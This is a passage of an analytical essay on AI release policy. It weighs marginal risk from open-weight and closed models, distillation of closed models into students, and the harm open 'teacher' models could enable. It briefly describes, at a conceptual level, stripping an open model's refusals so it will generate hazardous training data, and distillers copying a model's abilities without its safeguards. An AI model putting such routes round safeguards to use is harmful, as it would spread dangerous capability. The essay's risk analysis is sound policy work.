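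That reply works when several developers might each cause the same disaster, but not for the ten releases, because each adds its 4 points to what the last one could already do. A better reply is that harm may not rise in proportion to the 40-point gain in ability, since people also improve their defences in the meantime. But a developer would have to show this, and comparing each model only with the one before it does not show it.

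The obvious remedy is a fixed baseline. Suppose governments would tolerate a rise of at most 25 points since 2023. The first six releases would bring the total rise to 24, and the seventh would exceed the limit.

The Frontier Model Forum points out that a developer that keeps to a fixed standard may fall behind others that don't, whereas comparing each model with the current state of things allows "risk creep". The Forum considers the choice between them an open question. It is also somewhat arbitrary to blame the seventh release, which adds no more than each of the other six did. Stopping it achieves very little if someone else would publish a similar model a month later.

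I think developers should report both comparisons. The rise in risk since a fixed date helps show whether the world has become too dangerous, and the lag formula shows how much one developer could change that by holding back. A release can have a tiny marginal risk in a situation that is already unacceptable, and governments then need to address all the developers at once.

Some companies already consider both a model's total risk and how much it adds to the risk from other models. Google defines its danger levels for misuse by comparison with a world without generative AI, but considers other public models when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other developers' models. If a comparison with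 those models plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and a separate trust that helps oversee the company must both approve the risk report.

### Everyone else's decisions

Each developer's `L` depends on what the other developers do. Suppose five companies have similar models, and each expects another to publish within a month if it holds back. Each can honestly report that publishing would add only 8 units of harm. But if all five held back for a year, they would prevent 96 units. Their individual assessments leave out most of this harm because each company treats the other four's decisions as fixed.

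Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a worker who spends time in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that protecting the worker would have changed nothing, since he would still have been exposed at the other four. Some courts would still hold every owner liable. The comparison is a good reason to doubt that "someone else would have done it" removes a developer's responsibility, but it doesn't show that one developer holding back alone would prevent any harm.

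It may prevent very little. If four of the five companies agreed to wait and the fifth published after a month, the four would together have prevented 8 units and given up whatever good their models could have done. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* warns that some proposed US laws would make it a crime to upload or even download certain open models. It argues that lawmakers put too much faith in safeguards inside the model and overlook those outside it, such as software updates, content moderation, and controls on the ingredients for weapons.

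So a single company can reasonably treat `L` as mostly outside its control, but a government or a group of companies can't, because they can lengthen it, for instance by agreeing on common tests before any of them publishes or by making closed models' outputs harder to harvest.

### Should a closed release count its copies?

Suppose a developer sells access to a closed model that causes 2 units of harm a month, or 48 units over 24 months. In month 4, another company publishes a student trained on the closed model's answers. The student has enough of the closed model's abilities to add 4 units a month, which is half the difference between open and closed access. That adds 80 units over the remaining 20 months. A developer that assesses only its own customers' use would therefore report 48 of the 128 units.

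However, the closed model accounts for all 80 units only if nobody could have made the student without it. Suppose the student's developer could have used another closed model, or its own training methods, and published an equally capable model in month 7. Then the closed model brought the harm forward by three months and added 12 units. If it saved the developer only one month, it added 4 units. The closed model's developer can fairly make the same "it would have happened anyway" argument as the publisher of an open model.

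Published safety frameworks mostly leave such copies out. Anthropic recommends that developers whose models could help with chemical or biological weapons show that neither using their products nor stealing the model's weights would make people much more likely to cause a catastrophe. The recommendation doesn't cover students trained on the model's answers. Google's framework defines misuse risk in terms of "deployed or exfiltrated models", meaning Google models that people use or steal, and doesn't mention distillation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk assessments to models that OpenAI has deployed, which excludes another company's student. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was also rewriting its main safety policy in August, so its rules may have changed since.

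The original version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to protecting even its less capable models against distillation attacks. In October 2024, Anthropic dropped that commitment on the grounds that those models weren't yet dangerous, but added that distillation remained a concern for more capable ones. It has since built strong defences, so it evidently takes the problem seriously. It could also discuss copies in its risk reports, which can cover any other factors that matter, but its policy doesn't require this.

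No one prominent seems to argue for counting copies, perhaps because doing so would require closed developers to accept some responsibility for open models and supporters of open models to accept that the copies do harm.

If a closed developer plans for the theft of its model's weights because theft is foreseeable, it should plan for distillation for the same reason. The most natural reply from closed developers is that the distiller is to blame. The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief on distillation describes "malicious actors" who often break a developer's terms to copy its model's abilities without its safety measures. The developers may well be right about blame, but a risk assessment forecasts what will happen, and Anthropic and Google already include weight theft in their assessments, although a thief is at least as much to blame as a distiller.

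Sometimes the copier and the closed developer are the same company. CNAS gives the example of Black Forest Labs, which distilled its best image-generating model into smaller open-weight versions. Such a company can't blame anyone else for the open versions, and it can assess them before release.

Another reply is that students lag most where the risk is greatest. Closed models refuse many dangerous requests, so distillers can't easily collect the most dangerous answers. Kimi K3, for example, was far behind the best American models at attacking Chrome. If a student added only a tenth of the difference in harm, it would add 16 units over 20 months instead of 80.

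I wouldn't rely on this much, though. Moonshot's next model was far better at hacking, and open models can gain harmful abilities even from a closed model's harmless-looking answers.

A developer that counts copies could still release closed models, and it could estimate how much harm its defences prevent. If hiding the reasoning and banning fake accounts delayed the student from month 4 to month 10, the student could cause harm for 14 months instead of 20, which would prevent 24 units of harm. The developer could compare that with the burden on honest customers. A forecast of when open copies might appear would fit easily into existing procedures. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, for example, staff already choose comparable models as a reference class and record whether Meta plans a closed or an open release.

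### When a model helps to set its own baseline

Leaving out copies can also distort a closed developer's later decisions. Suppose a company sells access to a model, and others use its answers to train an open-weight student with weak safeguards. When the company assesses its next model, it concludes that its own safeguards matter less because a similar open model with weak safeguards is already available. Each step looks reasonable, but the company helped create the baseline it now uses to justify that conclusion.

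Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that its own systems add relatively little to the "risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". But if its model's answers helped train some of those systems, their risks were not entirely unavoidable for Anthropic. A careful developer would try to estimate what rivals could have built without its model and use that as the baseline. This would be difficult because nobody outside the rival company knows how much the answers helped. The developer could at least give a range, using one baseline that includes the models suspected of having been trained on its model's answers and another that excludes them.

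The same problem affects open developers. A company that publishes one strong model and compares its next model with it will find that the new one adds very little risk.

### A teacher without terms

An open release also gives everyone another model whose outputs they can use as training data. A closed model's developer can charge for answers and close suspicious accounts, but the publisher of an open-weight model can't even see who is generating training data with it.

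More importantly, people can remove an open model's refusals before they use it as a teacher. A closed model will usually refuse to write thousands of detailed answers about making a virus more dangerous, but a modified open model will write whatever it can. If a model's developers left such material out of its training, an attacker who wants to put the knowledge back needs good data, and an open teacher with the right knowledge could generate it on a private machine.

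Tests of a single model don't capture how much other models could learn from it. Wallace and colleagues didn't set out to measure this when OpenAI assessed gpt-oss. The omission probably mattered little for gpt-oss, since similar open models were already available to learn from, but it would matter more for a model that was clearly ahead of other open ones.

*Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall et al., 2023) anticipated part of this problem. It argued that cheaper fine-tuning of open models would lead more people to misuse them. Some groups want to carry out an attack but find it too difficult or expensive, and each fall in cost makes it worthwhile for a few more of them. Training on a stronger model's outputs was one way to cut the cost. The paper noted disagreement among experts about how well this worked but predicted that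 it would improve, and the reasoning models of 2025 showed that it had.

The lag formula also applies to teaching. Suppose people use the new open model to train small students that run on laptops, and these students cause 1 extra unit of harm a month. If a similar open teacher would have arrived six months later, the release adds only 6 units through these students, bringing its total from 48 to 54. The release adds more if the teacher also speeds up the next generation of open models. If that generation would cause 15 units a month instead of 10, and it arrives two months earlier because of the release, the release adds another 10 units.

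Open teachers have benefits too. Chan and colleagues mention researchers who study how models work and people who adapt models to languages that large companies neglect. Developers can also use an open teacher without breaking anyone's terms, so they may have less reason to harvest answers from Claude or GPT. An open teacher can also write refusals for other models to train on. These benefits count in an open teacher's favor, but they don't eliminate its effect on risk.

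### What defenders do with the time

The examples so far assume that an open model does the same amount of harm every month. That is too pessimistic, especially in cybersecurity, because defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders may have an advantage. OpenAI wants them to find and fix weaknesses before the ability to attack becomes widespread. OpenAI has a commercial interest in selling its models to defenders, but the argument is sound and gives a clearer reason to care about the lag.

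Suppose defenders need six months with a new model to fix the worst problems, whether they use it through an API or download it. After that, an open model causes only 4 units of harm a month instead of 10. Each of the first six months of delay then prevents 8 units of harm, as before, but each later month prevents only 2. If a working chain produces an open model in month 2, defenders get only two of the six most valuable months, and defences that delay the open model to month 6 gain them the other four.

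Publishing a model may also help defenders work faster, since a hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software might not be able to afford a closed model. Suppose open weights let defenders finish in four months instead of six. Over 24 months, publishing immediately would cause 10 × 4 + 4 × 20, or 120 units of harm. Selling access until a similar open model arrived in month 6 would cause 2 × 6 + 4 × 18, or 84. Publishing would add 36 units instead of 48. It would be the safer choice only if defenders benefited much more than this or the closed model were much easier to misuse.

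How much defenders gain depends on the threat. Google recommends moderate protection for the weights of models that could greatly help with cyberattacks, partly because automated defence and changes in people's behaviour could limit the damage. It is more worried about leaks of models that could help with certain biological and chemical weapons, because defences against those are hard to build. A company can release a software update overnight, but developing a new vaccine takes much longer. The same `L` can therefore give defenders enough time to prepare for hacking but far too little to prepare for a biological attack.

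### If distillation adds little

Researchers disagree about how much distillation helps. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* notes that a teacher's outputs don't always improve a student, while CNAS lists distillation as one of three ways for Chinese developers to catch up, along with espionage and getting more computing power. If closed models' answers make little difference, some of these arguments may no longer hold.

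The lag formula still holds, because it depends on when a similar open model will arrive and not on why. If developers catch up mainly through their own research, publishing a model that others will soon match still adds little harm. The objection about small steps also holds, since ten releases that each add 4 points add 40 in total, whichever models' outputs they were trained on. Each developer's `L` also still depends on what the others decide.

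The case for counting the harm from copies against the closed models they were trained on becomes much weaker. If a student would have arrived only a month later without its teacher, the teacher added 4 units of harm instead of 80, and leaving that out of a safety framework would be a small mistake. Defences against distillation would also do less to lengthen `L`. To give defenders more time, a government would have to rely on other measures, such as limits on advanced chips or agreements about when to publish.

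The argument about open teachers would still partly hold. Leading developers might gain little from one another's models, but small models have improved a great deal by training on R1's reasoning traces. Publishing a large open model can therefore still lead to many smaller ones that run on ordinary computers, even if the large model learned almost nothing from Claude or GPT.
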